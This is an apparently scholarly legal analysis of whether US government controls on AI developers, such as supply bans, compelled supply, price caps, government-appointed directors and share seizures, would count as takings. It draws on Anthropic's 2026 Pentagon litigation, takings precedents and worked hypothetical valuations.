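Hegseth made formal designations under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. The Pentagon had justified the designation by warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access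 or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. She also noted that, immediately after the designation, an official had told the company a deal was "very close."

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work that the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim (Reuters, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

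The two rulings' accounts of why the Pentagon acted are hard to reconcile, but both rulings can stand. The government had told the D.C. Circuit that the designations were distinct actions under different statutes (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)). The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, on October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

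### Why Anthropic did not claim a taking

Anthropic feared that the measures would eliminate at least half, and possibly all, of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Yet none of the five counts in its California complaint alleges a taking.

Much of the threatened loss was future government business, which no company has a property right in. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, and a supplier loses no property if the Pentagon simply stops buying from it.

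Hegseth's order to contractors offers a better basis for a claim. Under *Omnia*, a company usually can't recover when a government order forces its customers to stop buying. But *A&D Auto Sales* leaves room for a claim when the government aims to end the company's contracts, and Hegseth named Anthropic. Anthropic could try to recover the value of existing contracts with, for example, an aircraft maker that used Claude only for its civilian business, but it would have to show which contracts it lost because of the order. Lin recorded that one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, but she suspended the measures after 27 days, which limited the damage.

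Anthropic's success on its other claims could also make a takings claim harder to win. A takings claim requires an authorized government act. Under *Darby*, officials who misread a statute in good faith can still commit a taking, but Lin found that the Pentagon had acted to punish a critic. The government could argue that such an order was so far outside Hegseth's role that it was not an authorized act of the United States, and stronger proof of retaliation would support that argument.

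The First Amendment claim avoids these problems because a company can challenge punishment for its speech without proving that it lost property. Anthropic also won in California under the Due Process Clause, which requires a fair procedure before the government takes away life, liberty or property. Lin based the due process ruling on liberty. Courts recognize a liberty interest when the government both damages someone's reputation and removes a legal right. Anthropic had lost its right to be considered for federal work, so the government owed it notice and a chance to respond. Lin did not decide whether Anthropic had also lost property. She rejected another claim, that the President had violated the separation of powers.

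These claims also offered a more useful remedy than money, because Lin could set the measures aside.

### When a duty to supply becomes an appropriation

Hegseth's announcement of the ban also required Anthropic to keep providing its services to the Pentagon for up to six months, and the President threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful. Three days earlier, Hegseth had warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions.

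If the Pentagon paid the contract price during those six months, Anthropic would have little to recover. An order removing the two restrictions would also take away Anthropic's control over how the customer uses the model, and that loss is harder to value. Just compensation depends on what a buyer would pay. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, so an unrestricted model might sell for no more than a restricted one. Anthropic objected on grounds of safety and principle, and the Takings Clause does not provide compensation for those concerns.

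A duty to supply looks most like an appropriation when the owner must give the goods away. Minnesota's 2020 Alec Smith insulin law requires large manufacturers to provide free insulin to residents who cannot afford it. When a pharmacy gives out an emergency 30-day supply, the manufacturer must replace it or reimburse the pharmacy. Manufacturers that refuse face fines starting at $200,000 a month.

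The drug industry's trade association sued to block the law, relying on the same rule that protected the raisin growers in *Horne*. A federal district court dismissed the case in 2021 because manufacturers could seek compensation in state court. The Eighth Circuit reversed in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Williams* (2023). It reasoned that suing for compensation was not an adequate remedy, because the law would keep requiring free insulin and manufacturers would have to sue repeatedly. The court did not decide whether the law takes property.

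The comparison with *Horne* is strong for insulin because a manufacturer cannot sell a vial it has given away. But an AI developer with spare chips can give a federal agency free access to a model and still sell access to everyone else. A court would therefore be more likely to treat a free-access requirement as a duty to serve than as an appropriation of the model.

The developer has a stronger case if it must give the government a copy of the weights to run on federal servers. The developer would keep its own copy, but the government would gain a license that it would normally have to buy. *Horne* quoted an old statement that the government may not use a patented invention without paying, which suggests that a taking can occur even if the owner keeps possession. This argument remains uncertain because the Federal Circuit has been less generous to patent owners and weights are normally trade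 secrets.

### How courts judge price caps

If the government pays too little, the closest precedents are cases about electricity and gas companies. These companies must serve the public at prices regulators set, so courts ask whether those prices are so low that they confiscate the companies' property.

In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), regulators had cut a gas company's rates to allow a 6.5 percent return on its investment, and the company objected to how they had valued its property. The Supreme Court upheld the rates and held that the overall result matters more than the method. The return should be comparable to what investors earn on businesses with similar risks, and high enough to keep the company financially sound and able to raise capital.

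*Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989) shows how large a loss this test allows. Duquesne had spent about $35 million planning nuclear plants that it later canceled, and Pennsylvania law barred it from charging customers for them. The Court found no taking because the rule reduced the company's annual revenue allowance by only 0.4 percent. But it warned against switching rate-setting methods so that investors bear the losses from bad investments and are denied the gains from good ones. A developer could cite that warning if the government capped the price of its one successful model after leaving it to cover the cost of several failed training runs.

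These cases protect companies that cannot leave the market. If a developer is free to stop selling, a court would probably uphold a low price cap. In *Bowles v. Willingham* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld wartime rent control partly because the law did not require anyone to offer an apartment for rent. A developer that has to serve the government at a fixed price is more like a utility, because it cannot stop selling.

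The return the developer should earn is less clear. Training frontier models is much riskier than distributing gas, so investors expect far more than 6.5 percent. Courts also have no established way to divide training costs among a model's customers.

### A license below cost

Suppose an order forces the hypothetical developer to provide its model to federal agencies for a year for $150 million. At market prices, the agencies would pay $500 million. Serving them adds $200 million in computing and other running costs, and their share of the company's fixed costs is $250 million.

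| How a court might judge the price | Benchmark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| As payment for something the government took | Market price of $500 million | $350 million |
| By the full cost of serving the agencies | $450 million | $300 million |
| By the running costs alone | $200 million | $50 million |
| By the developer's overall profit on the model | $3.65 billion a year | Profit falls by 9.6%, to $3.3 billion |

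The government would prefer the last row. A developer that still earns $3.3 billion can probably pay its debts and attract investors, so the price might be lawful under *Hope* and *Duquesne* even though it does not cover the running costs.

The developer could answer with *Brooks-Scanlon v. Railroad Commission* (1920). A lumber company in Louisiana ran a railroad at a loss, and the state wanted it to keep the railroad running because the lumber business was profitable. The Supreme Court held that the state could not make the company subsidize the railroad with its lumber profits. The developer's commercial sales resemble the lumber business, since the government does not regulate their price or guarantee their profit. A court that accepted this comparison would look only at the federal license and would probably ask whether its price covers the full cost, because the Supreme Court upheld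 a rate that did in *Florida Power*, the case about utility poles.

A developer that voluntarily offers a discount has no claim to compensation for it. For example, Anthropic committed resources to help secure critical software, at no charge to national security customers, and could not recover the cost of those resources.

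## Government-appointed directors

A government-appointed director helps choose and supervise the developer's managers, whereas a price cap or a sales ban leaves those managers to run the company. No court has decided whether a law that puts such a director on an AI developer's board takes property, so the conclusions here about developers are inferences from cases about railroads, banks and other companies.

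### What a board controls

Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and most other large American companies, puts a company's business under the direction of its board. The directors hire and fire the chief executive, approve the budget, issue new shares and decide whether the company sues. At an AI developer, they can also decide whether to start a training run or release a model. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers, but they can't give the managers orders.

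Directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires informed decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which requires putting the company's interests ahead of their own and those of whoever appointed them. A government-appointed director of an ordinary company therefore must not vote to give an agency the model's weights just because the Commerce Secretary wants them.

Directors have looser duties at a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose. Anthropic is one, and its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. A government-appointed director there could vote for an expensive safety measure with little legal risk.

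### Whether anyone owns the power to choose directors

The power to elect directors belongs to the shareholders, because a share is property and the vote is one of the rights that come with it. The company does not own this power, and Delaware law forbids a company to vote shares of its own that it has bought back. The directors do not own it either, because a board seat is an office that they may not sell.

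State law defines shareholders' voting rights and can change them. In *CTS Corporation v. Dynamics Corporation of America* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld an Indiana law under which someone who bought a controlling block of shares could vote them only if the other shareholders agreed. The Court treated defining voting rights as a normal part of corporate law. It did not consider whether the law took property, because the challengers relied on securities law and the Commerce Clause.

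The number of votes a shareholder had also matters. When the government gets two of nine board seats, an investor with 1 percent of the votes loses no power to choose directors, because that investor had none. A founder with 60 percent, who could choose all nine directors, can now choose only seven. Buyers often pay extra for control, so the founder has lost something with a market value.

The Court protected the power to choose a board in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). New Hampshire had rewritten the college's charter, raising the number of trustees from twelve to twenty-one and letting the state's executive appoint the new ones. The trustees had no financial stake in the college, but the Court held that the charter was a contract and that the state had unconstitutionally impaired it.

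That ruling does not directly help a developer, because the Contracts Clause limits the states, not Congress. States also responded to it by reserving the power to amend the charters they grant. But Delaware's reserved power belongs to the state, so a federal agency could not easily argue that a company had agreed to federal directors by incorporating there.

A court would probably accept that a controlling block of votes is property, but it would be less likely to accept that every shareholder owns a share of control.

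### Who could sue, and for what

Delaware courts ask who suffered the harm and who would receive the money. If the answer is the company, a shareholder may sue only on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit.

This rule defeated the largest modern claim over lost control, *Starr International v. United States* (2017). In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion, and the government received a 79.9 percent stake with matching voting rights. Starr, a major shareholder, sued. The Claims Court found that the government had acted illegally but awarded nothing, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. The Federal Circuit held that Starr could not bring the claim, because if AIG had issued its stock too cheaply, the injured party was AIG. AIG's board had already decided not to sue.

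A board with a government majority is even less likely to sue the government. In *First Hartford v. United States* (1999), the Federal Circuit let a shareholder sue on behalf of a failed bank because the federal agency running the bank had an obvious conflict of interest. A developer's shareholders could ask to sue on the developer's behalf on the same ground.

The developer could sue if government directors entered its offices, disclosed its secrets or used its assets for the government. A founder who lost majority voting control would have the strongest personal claim. If the founder's shares in the hypothetical $400 billion developer would sell for $46 billion with control and $40 billion without it, the founder could claim up to $6 billion. Ordinary shareholders whose shares fell in price would probably have to rely on a derivative suit.

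### Four versions on a nine-seat board

Suppose Congress imposes one of four arrangements on that developer without its consent and offers it nothing in return. The losses in the table are assumptions about how investors would react.

| Version | What the government can do | Fall in the company's value | Claim based on the right to exclude | Claim under *Penn Central* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting observer | Attend meetings and read board papers | $0.4 billion (0.1%) | Fairly strong, but for little money | Very weak |
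| Two directors | Cast two of nine votes | $4 billion (1%) | Uncertain | Very weak |
| Five directors | Win any majority vote | $100 billion (25%) | Fairly strong | Uncertain |
| Special share | Veto listed decisions | $20 billion (5%) | Weak | Weak until the government uses the veto |

The observer seat fits *Cedar Point* rather well because the law would give an outsider a continuing right to enter a closed boardroom, even though it looks like the least intrusive arrangement. Ten meetings a year is far less than the 120 days allowed to the union organizers in that case, but the Court did not treat the number of days as decisive. The government could avoid this argument by having the observer join by video, or by making the seat a condition of a license for dangerous models. Under *Penn Central*, the company would have almost no loss to show unless the observer passed the company's secrets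 to a rival. The company's stronger claim is therefore that it lost its right to exclude outsiders, although a court might award only a nominal sum.

Two government directors also attend board meetings and may inspect the company's records. The company would argue that it has lost the right to keep the government out of its private deliberations. The government would answer that a vote is not a physical entry and that shareholders never had a right to sit in the boardroom. Its two directors need three allies to carry a vote, so they affect the outcome only when the other seven disagree. A claim based on a 1 percent loss has no realistic chance under *Penn Central*. The right to exclude is again the better argument, but a court could easily limit it to the directors' physical presence and deny compensation for their votes.

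With five directors, the government can replace the chief executive, stop a training run and decide who has access to the data centers. The shareholders keep their dividends and can sell their shares. Their best argument compares this control with the seizure of the mine in *Pewee Coal*, whose owner also kept title. The developer would say that the right to exclude means little once the government chooses the people who exercise it. The government would reply that it has not taken possession of anything, because its directors still owe their duties to the company. That reply fails if the statute requires the directors to put federal goals first.

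Under *Penn Central*, a 25 percent loss is smaller than courts have usually required. The other factors would favor the developer, since few investors in an unlicensed company expect the government to choose its managers. The appropriation argument is still stronger because it does not depend on the size of the loss. But it would require extending *Cedar Point* from land to corporate control, and a cautious court might refuse.

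The special share, by contrast, gives the government only a veto, for example over starting a very large training run, releasing a new model or selling the company to a foreign buyer. Nobody enters the premises, and the government cannot order the company to do anything, so the veto resembles a licensing requirement written into the charter. The developer could argue that the government has acquired something valuable for free, because investors pay for veto rights. But courts do not treat a zoning board's power to veto a building as property taken from the landowner.

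The developer's better claim against a special share is therefore under *Penn Central*, and its strength depends on how the government uses the veto. If officials refuse to let the developer release a $140 billion model, the analysis is the same as for a deployment ban. Before any refusal, the developer can prove only that investors are worried about a refusal.

### Union Pacific, Comsat and U.S. Steel

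The government has put directors on private boards before without paying for the seats. Congress chartered the Union Pacific Railroad in 1862 and let the President appoint two directors, who could not own the railroad's stock. In 1864 it raised the number to five, and the stockholders elected the other fifteen. Every committee had to include at least one government director, and the government directors reported to the Secretary of the Interior.

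In return, the company received public land along its route and loans of government bonds worth $16,000 to $48,000 per mile of track. Congress had also reserved the right to amend the charter. In the *Sinking-Fund Cases* (1879), the Supreme Court relied on that right when it let Congress make the company set aside money to repay its debts. The government directors were not a taking because investors had joined a company that Congress had created by charter and largely financed.

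Comsat, a private satellite company that Congress authorized in 1962 to take part in a global communications network, received less money from the government. The President appointed three of its fifteen directors with the Senate's approval, telephone and telegraph companies that held stock elected six, and the other stockholders elected the remaining six. The charter explains this arrangement better than any subsidy does, because its terms were public before Comsat sold its first shares in 1964.

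U.S. Steel is a closer comparison to an AI developer because it had existed for more than a century before the government acquired powers over it. In June 2025, President Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company. The government received one special share that pays no dividends and lets it appoint one director. The company also needs the consent of President Trump or his designee before it moves its headquarters from Pittsburgh, changes its name, cuts promised investments, transfers production or jobs abroad, or closes certain plants. After his presidency, the Treasury and Commerce departments will hold this power. In September 2025, the administration used its leverage to stop the company from ending steel processing at its plant in Granite City, Illinois.

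American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* describes the special share as a condition of the merger, so consent is the main explanation for it. Federal law let the President block the purchase on national security grounds, as President Biden had done in January 2025, and Nippon accepted the terms to get approval. The government could ask for similar terms if a foreign investor wanted to buy an AI developer. Consent would not explain a special share imposed on a developer that had not asked the government for anything.

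### When the government replaces the whole board

Banking cases show that the government can sometimes take complete control without paying. In *California Housing Securities v. United States* (1992), federal regulators put the savings association Saratoga into conservatorship and then receivership. A federal agency occupied its offices and ran its business. Saratoga's owner argued that this was a physical taking under *Loretto*, the cable box case.

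The Federal Circuit rejected the claim. Saratoga had accepted federal deposit insurance and the regulation that came with it, so it had no right to exclude the government when the law allowed a takeover. Its owner also could not reasonably have expected to avoid a takeover.

The court applied the same reasoning in *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994). In 1985 the Comptroller of the Currency closed a New York bank after examiners found large liabilities missing from its books. Its parent company insisted that the bank had been solvent. The court held that the company had no takings claim, either for the physical takeover or under the *Penn Central* factors, because banks had long operated under rules that let the government close them.

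These cases would be strong precedents for a federal takeover of a developer under a law that already applied when it trained its models. They help the government much less today because developers have no federal insurance and no statute lets an agency appoint a conservator for an AI company, so a court could not easily find that developers' owners had given up the right to exclude.

### Worker directors in Germany

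In 1979, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a 1976 law that required companies with more than 2,000 employees to give workers' representatives half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Several companies and employers' associations argued that the law violated the shareholders' property rights.

The court upheld the law without requiring compensation. It accepted that the German constitution protects shares, but the constitution also lets the legislature define the content and limits of property. The court thought the legislature had more freedom to regulate shares in large companies than property on which an owner's personal liberty depends. It also stressed that the shareholders kept the final word, because their side could in practice choose the chair, who had a second vote to break a tie.

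This ruling would not bind an American court, and the Takings Clause has no similar statement that legislatures define property. The government could still use the reasoning to defend appointing two directors out of nine. It offers little support for appointing five, because the shareholders would no longer have the final word. The seats in Germany also went to people who worked for the company, whereas a government director represents its regulator.

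### Senator Sanders's proposal to take half the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much broader plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18, 2026. It would impose a one-time tax on companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centers, computing hardware or advanced robotics. They would have to pay in newly issued stock until the Treasury held 50 percent of every class of shares. This requirement would override anything in a company's charter.

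A seven-member commission, appointed by the President with the Senate's approval, would vote the shares. It would have to put as many of its own representatives on each board as the shares allow. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company." Nobody could sue them for pursuing those goals.

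The bill does not fix the number of seats. In a company with one class of stock and many small shareholders, half the shares could be enough to elect the entire board. If the government votes all its shares and the other holders vote 80 percent of theirs, the government casts about 56 percent of the votes. It could then fill all nine seats, four more than in the five-director version.

At Anthropic, one share of Class T stock elects most of the board, and one share of Class F stock carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. If the company issued a second share of each to the government and each class kept its total voting power, the government would hold half the votes in each of the two classes. The bill has no rule for breaking a tie.

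The law professor Ilya Somin objected to the plan before Sanders published the text. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, he argues that stock is private property and that seizing half of it is plain confiscation. Taking only half is no defense in his view, since the Court found a taking in *Loretto* even though the cable equipment took up a tiny part of a building. He also thinks calling the seizure a tax changes nothing. Otherwise, he writes, the government could take a house by demanding a tax payable in rights to use the land.

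Under the text, no shareholder would hand over any existing shares, a complication that Somin did not address. American Action Forum explains that a company with 100 shares would instead issue another 100 to the Treasury. If the hypothetical developer did this, its existing shareholders would own half of a $400 billion company and lose $200 billion. The company would still have the same chips, models and cash.

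The government could use *Starr* to argue that the shareholders' loss is derivative, and then argue that the company has lost nothing. A court would probably not accept both arguments, because then nobody could challenge the transfer. It would be more natural to let the company sue for the value of the stock it had to issue for free.

The tax label is a more serious defense than Somin allows. The Supreme Court said in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) that taxes are not takings, and courts have upheld some very heavy ones. But in *Brushaber v. Union Pacific* (1916) it left room to treat a supposed tax as confiscation if it is arbitrary enough. The voting terms are the best evidence for Somin's view. The commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*,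 from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. A tax can raise money without giving the government control of the taxpayer, and the companies could not choose to pay in cash instead.

A court would therefore probably find a taking, at least of control. The outcome would be less certain if the bill demanded non-voting shares, or cash of the same value. Opponents would also argue that the tax is a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

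The courts are unlikely to have to decide the question soon. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no action since the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

A developer that offers the government stock, as OpenAI's chief executive reportedly did with 5 percent, has no takings claim if the offer is voluntary. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, doubt that such deals happen on ordinary market terms when the buyer also controls federal contracts and regulatory approvals. Under the Medicare cases, that pressure alone would probably not amount to compulsion.

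### Taking only the shares that control Anthropic

Sanders's plan would take half of a company's economic value along with half of its votes. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that the government could take the votes alone. In a company with 100 million ordinary shares at $2 each, the government would need to buy 51 percent, for $102 million, to gain control. At Anthropic, it would need only the single Class T share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the single Class F share, held by a company the seven founders own.

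Neither share has any claim to profits or assets. Porcaro accepts that a court would give them some value because control is worth something, but he thinks the price might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic then hoped to go public at. He also thinks the other shareholders would have a weak claim. They invested in a public benefit corporation whose directors may put its mission ahead of profit, and the company warned them in its prospectus that the trust might act against their interests. He considers such a seizure unlikely in the near future and expects a court to be skeptical of it.

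The law on compensation gives him considerable support. Courts base compensation on what the owner lost, not what the government gained. In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), the Supreme Court held that Washington State owed nothing for taking the interest on certain client funds that lawyers held, because the clients could not have earned net interest themselves. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so the trust might likewise receive nothing for its share.

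The founders' share is harder to value. If a buyer would pay even 5 percent of $1.4 trillion for control, the share is worth up to $70 billion. The government would answer that the share has no market price because the founders designed it to stay with them.

It is also unclear whether the shares would still work if the government held them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in their holding company for 90 days. If that rule still applied after a seizure, five founders could make the government's share lapse by resigning. The Class T share has no expiration date and would still elect most of the board. But taking only that share might not be enough, because Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

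Some of the trust's powers may also belong to the trust and not to whoever holds its share. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that under the charter in force before the public offering, nobody could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. The trust agreement was not public then. Congress could give the government every power it wanted by statute, but it would then be rewriting the charter for all shareholders as well as buying two shares.

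The government may also have to compensate the founders for a drop in the value of their ordinary shares. When it takes part of an owner's property and this lowers the value of the rest, it normally pays for both losses. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they hold roughly a tenth of the company. If the seizure cut Anthropic's value by 20 percent, shareholders would lose a total of $280 billion, including about $28 billion lost by the founders. To recover that loss, the founders would argue that they own the Class F share and their ordinary shares as one property. The government would point out that a separate company holds the Class F share.

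Other investors would find it harder to recover the remaining $252 billion because they never had control and knew it. But Porcaro overstates the importance of the public benefit form. Investors accepted controllers who had a duty to balance investors' returns against the mission, not controllers who could ignore those returns. The government's directors cannot simply run Anthropic for federal purposes while that duty remains, and if the government removes it, the investors have a better argument that the government took more than two shares.

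The discount would also apply only to control. If the new directors gave federal agencies free use of Anthropic's chips or a copy of its weights, the company would have a separate claim for that property, and a shareholder could try to bring that claim on its behalf, as in *First Hartford*. The government could probably gain control for much less than $1.4 trillion, but it would save little if its aim was to use what Anthropic owns.

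## Judging several controls together

A developer may face several of these controls at once, or one after another over a few years. Suppose Congress and two federal departments impose four of them on the invented developer worth $400 billion:

| Measure | Fall in the company's value | Share of the company | Likely test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two government directors | $12 billion | 3% | *Penn Central* |
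| Reserved compute | $20 billion | 5% | Physical taking |
| Release delay | $16 billion | 4% | *Penn Central* |
| Ban on foreign sales | $72 billion | 18% | *Penn Central* |
| All four | $120 billion | 30% | |

These are assumptions about how much each measure would lower the price a buyer would pay for the company. The directors lower the price more than they did alone, because investors who see three other controls expect the directors to press for more. The ban on foreign sales lowers the price slightly less than it did alone, because delaying a model leaves fewer foreign sales to lose.

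### Why the compute stands apart

Suppose the compute order gives the government exclusive use of 285,000 of the developer's own chips for four years. At $2 per chip per hour, that use is worth about $20 billion. A court would very probably find a physical taking, so the developer would not have to show that 5 percent is a large loss. Even if the order covered only one chip, the government would owe about $17,500 a year.

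The court would weigh the other $100 billion loss, 25 percent of the company's value, under the *Penn Central* balancing test. The developer cannot raise that figure to 30 percent by adding the compute back in, because the government already has to pay for that loss. If the government only ran remote jobs and the court found no physical taking, the court would weigh the whole $120 billion under *Penn Central*. But a claim based on a 30 percent loss would probably fail, just as one based on 25 percent would, so whether the developer recovers the $20 billion for compute depends on how the court classifies the compute order.

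A claim based on only one of the losses, whether 3, 4 or 18 percent, has almost no chance under *Penn Central*. Together the losses total 25 percent, still well below what courts have usually required.

Combining losses would help a smaller company more. Suppose a startup is worth $2 billion and loses $700 million to a ban on foreign sales, then $600 million to a release delay, then $400 million to a limit on how customers may use its model. The separate losses are 35, 30 and 20 percent of its original value, for a total of 85 percent. The government would want the court to judge each order alone. It would also argue that anyone who invested after the ban should have expected the later orders.

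### Five rejections in Monterey

The best precedent for looking at a series of decisions together is *City of Monterey v. Del Monte Dunes at Monterey* (1999). In 1981 the owners of a 37.6-acre oceanfront site in California applied to build 344 homes, about a third of what the zoning allowed. The city's planning commission refused but said it would look favorably on 264 homes. It then refused 264, suggested 224, and refused that too. The city council told the commission to consider 190 homes, and later approved a plan of that size with conditions. In 1986 the council rejected the final version, although the commission's staff had recommended it. By then the owners had received five formal decisions and drawn up 19 site plans.

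Del Monte Dunes, the company that owned the site by the end, argued that the city's demands combined to leave nowhere to build, though it did not object to them individually. The city wanted a public beach, a buffer beside a state park, and homes that could not be seen from the highway. Together, these demands pushed the buildings into a hollow. The city then refused to allow building there because an endangered butterfly might live in the hollow, although searches over five years had found one larva.

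A jury awarded the company $1.45 million, and the Supreme Court affirmed. The Court approved of the jury considering the final refusal in light of the whole history, including the city's shifting demands and evidence that the city had thought about buying the land as early as 1979.

An AI developer could face the same problem. If one department orders it to verify every customer's nationality and another forbids it to collect identity documents, each order may be reasonable alone, but together they prevent the developer from selling to anyone. If internal messages showed that officials kept tightening their demands until the company offered them stock or compute, that evidence would help the company as much as the plans to buy the land helped Del Monte Dunes.

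The precedent has serious limits, however. The jury could find for the company if the refusal did not substantially advance a legitimate public purpose, a test the Court abandoned six years later in *Lingle*. The jury gave a general verdict, so nobody knows whether it relied on that test or found that the land had no viable use left. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Juries OKd in Land Development Cases*, the company sold the land to the state for a small profit while the suit was under way, which would be hard to reconcile with a total loss.

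The Court also reviewed only one refusal by one city and did not add up losses from separate laws. A developer that asked the Claims Court to combine a Commerce Department ban with directors imposed by Congress would be seeking something new. It can put every measure in one complaint, because the defendant is always the United States, but the court may still analyze them one by one. Its best chance is to show that officials designed the measures as a single program or that each made the effects of the others worse.

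In *Del Monte Dunes*, the Court also said that *Dolan*'s requirement of rough proportionality applies when the government demands property in exchange for a permit, not when it refuses the permit. A developer could use *Dolan* to challenge a demand for compute as a condition of release, but not to challenge a release delay.

### When the dispute is ready for a court

A court usually will not decide a regulatory takings claim while the government may still grant permission, because the court cannot yet tell how far the restriction goes. Lawyers call such a claim unripe. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), a state agency had refused to let a landowner fill his wetlands for a beach club. The state said he should have applied for something more modest. The Supreme Court held that his claim was ripe because the agency had made clear that it would not let him fill the wetlands for any ordinary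 use, so another application would not have clarified the restriction's extent.

*Pakdel v. City and County of San Francisco* (2021) made the finality requirement easier to meet. The city let a couple convert their share of a building into a condominium on the condition that they offer their tenant a lifetime lease. They agreed, but months later asked the city to excuse them or pay them, and it refused. A federal appeals court dismissed their claim because they had asked too late in the city's procedure. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that "nothing more than de facto finality is necessary." Once the government has committed itself to a position, the owner's procedural mistakes do not make the claim unripe, although they may weaken it on the merits. But the Court added that a claim may be unripe if the government can still clarify or change its decision.

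*Pakdel* rested partly on the federal statute for suing state and local officials, so the Claims Court need not follow every step of its reasoning. The main question would still be whether the government has reached a final decision. In the combined case, the orders on directors and compute are final as soon as they take effect. The ban on foreign sales is not final if the developer can apply for licenses but has not done so. If it applies and the department leaves the application unanswered for a year, the developer can argue that the silence amounts to a refusal.

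Waiting is risky too, because a claim against the United States expires after six years. Owen (2022), in *The Realities of Takings Litigation*, traced 472 takings cases filed in the Claims Court between 2000 and 2014. The court dismissed 39 because the owner sued too late and only nine because the claim was unripe. In 1947 the Supreme Court let a landowner wait to sue until the government had finished gradually flooding his land. A developer probably could not rely on that ruling to wait for the last in a series of orders, since each order has a clear date, so the developer should count six years from the earliest one.

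### When control amounts to possession

If the government takes possession of the whole company, the developer no longer needs to add up percentage losses, and compensation may cover the value of the running business, as it did for the wartime laundry. No court has said how many partial controls amount to possession of a company.

The older cases suggest that whether the government has taken possession depends more on who gives the orders than on how much the owner loses. In *Central Eureka*, the owners could not mine any gold, but the government had not taken possession because it never used or ran the mines. In *Pewee Coal*, the mine stayed open and its own managers kept running it, but the government had taken possession because those managers had to act as its agents, under an American flag and signs declaring the mine United States property.

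On this reasoning, prohibitions do not amount to possession, however many there are. A developer that may not release, sell or export anything has lost nearly all its business, but nobody else is running the company. The situation is much closer to *Pewee Coal* if an agency selects the models the developer must train and sets the schedule, even if the developer makes a profit.

The four measures in the example fall well short of that. Two directors cannot outvote seven, and the company still chooses what to do with the rest of its chips. The government possesses only the reserved chips. The answer could change if the government chose a majority of the board, reserved most of the compute and required the managers to follow federal instructions.

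Owners have fared poorly in recent litigation. Owen counted 11 cases about federal management of companies in financial trouble. Four arose from the 2008 crisis, and all four failed. The other seven concerned the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and were still pending when he wrote, but the Federal Circuit rejected the leading claims in 2022. However, the companies in these cases either needed rescuing or had long been subject to laws allowing a government takeover, and neither is true of a healthy AI developer.

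### How often owners win

Five studies have tried to measure how often takings claims succeed, using different sets of cases. *On the Twenty-Fifth Anniversary of Lucas* (Brown and Merriam, 2017) used a search of two legal databases for every case that cited *Lucas*. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Takings* (Krier and Sterk, 2016) analyzed reported decisions of state and lower federal courts. Owen used court dockets, which let him include settlements and cases without a published opinion. *Daunting Odds* (Thrasher, 2025) counted regulatory takings decisions by the federal appeals courts. *State courts struggle to apply Penn Central test to regulatory takings* (Blevins, 2025) is a review of state cases for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents property owners.

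| Study | Sample | Period | Result for owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Merriam | More than 1,700 cases citing *Lucas* | 1992 to March 2017 | 27 wins (1.6%) |
| Krier and Sterk | More than 2,000 reported decisions | 1979 to 2012 | 30% to 33% for flooding and other harm from government projects, less than a third of that for regulation |
| Owen | 472 Claims Court cases | Filed 2000 to 2014 | Four wins on regulatory takings |
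| Thrasher | 366 federal appeals decisions | Almost 50 years | 24 wins (6.6%) |
| Blevins | 235 state cases under *Penn Central* | After 1978 | 28 wins (11.9%) |

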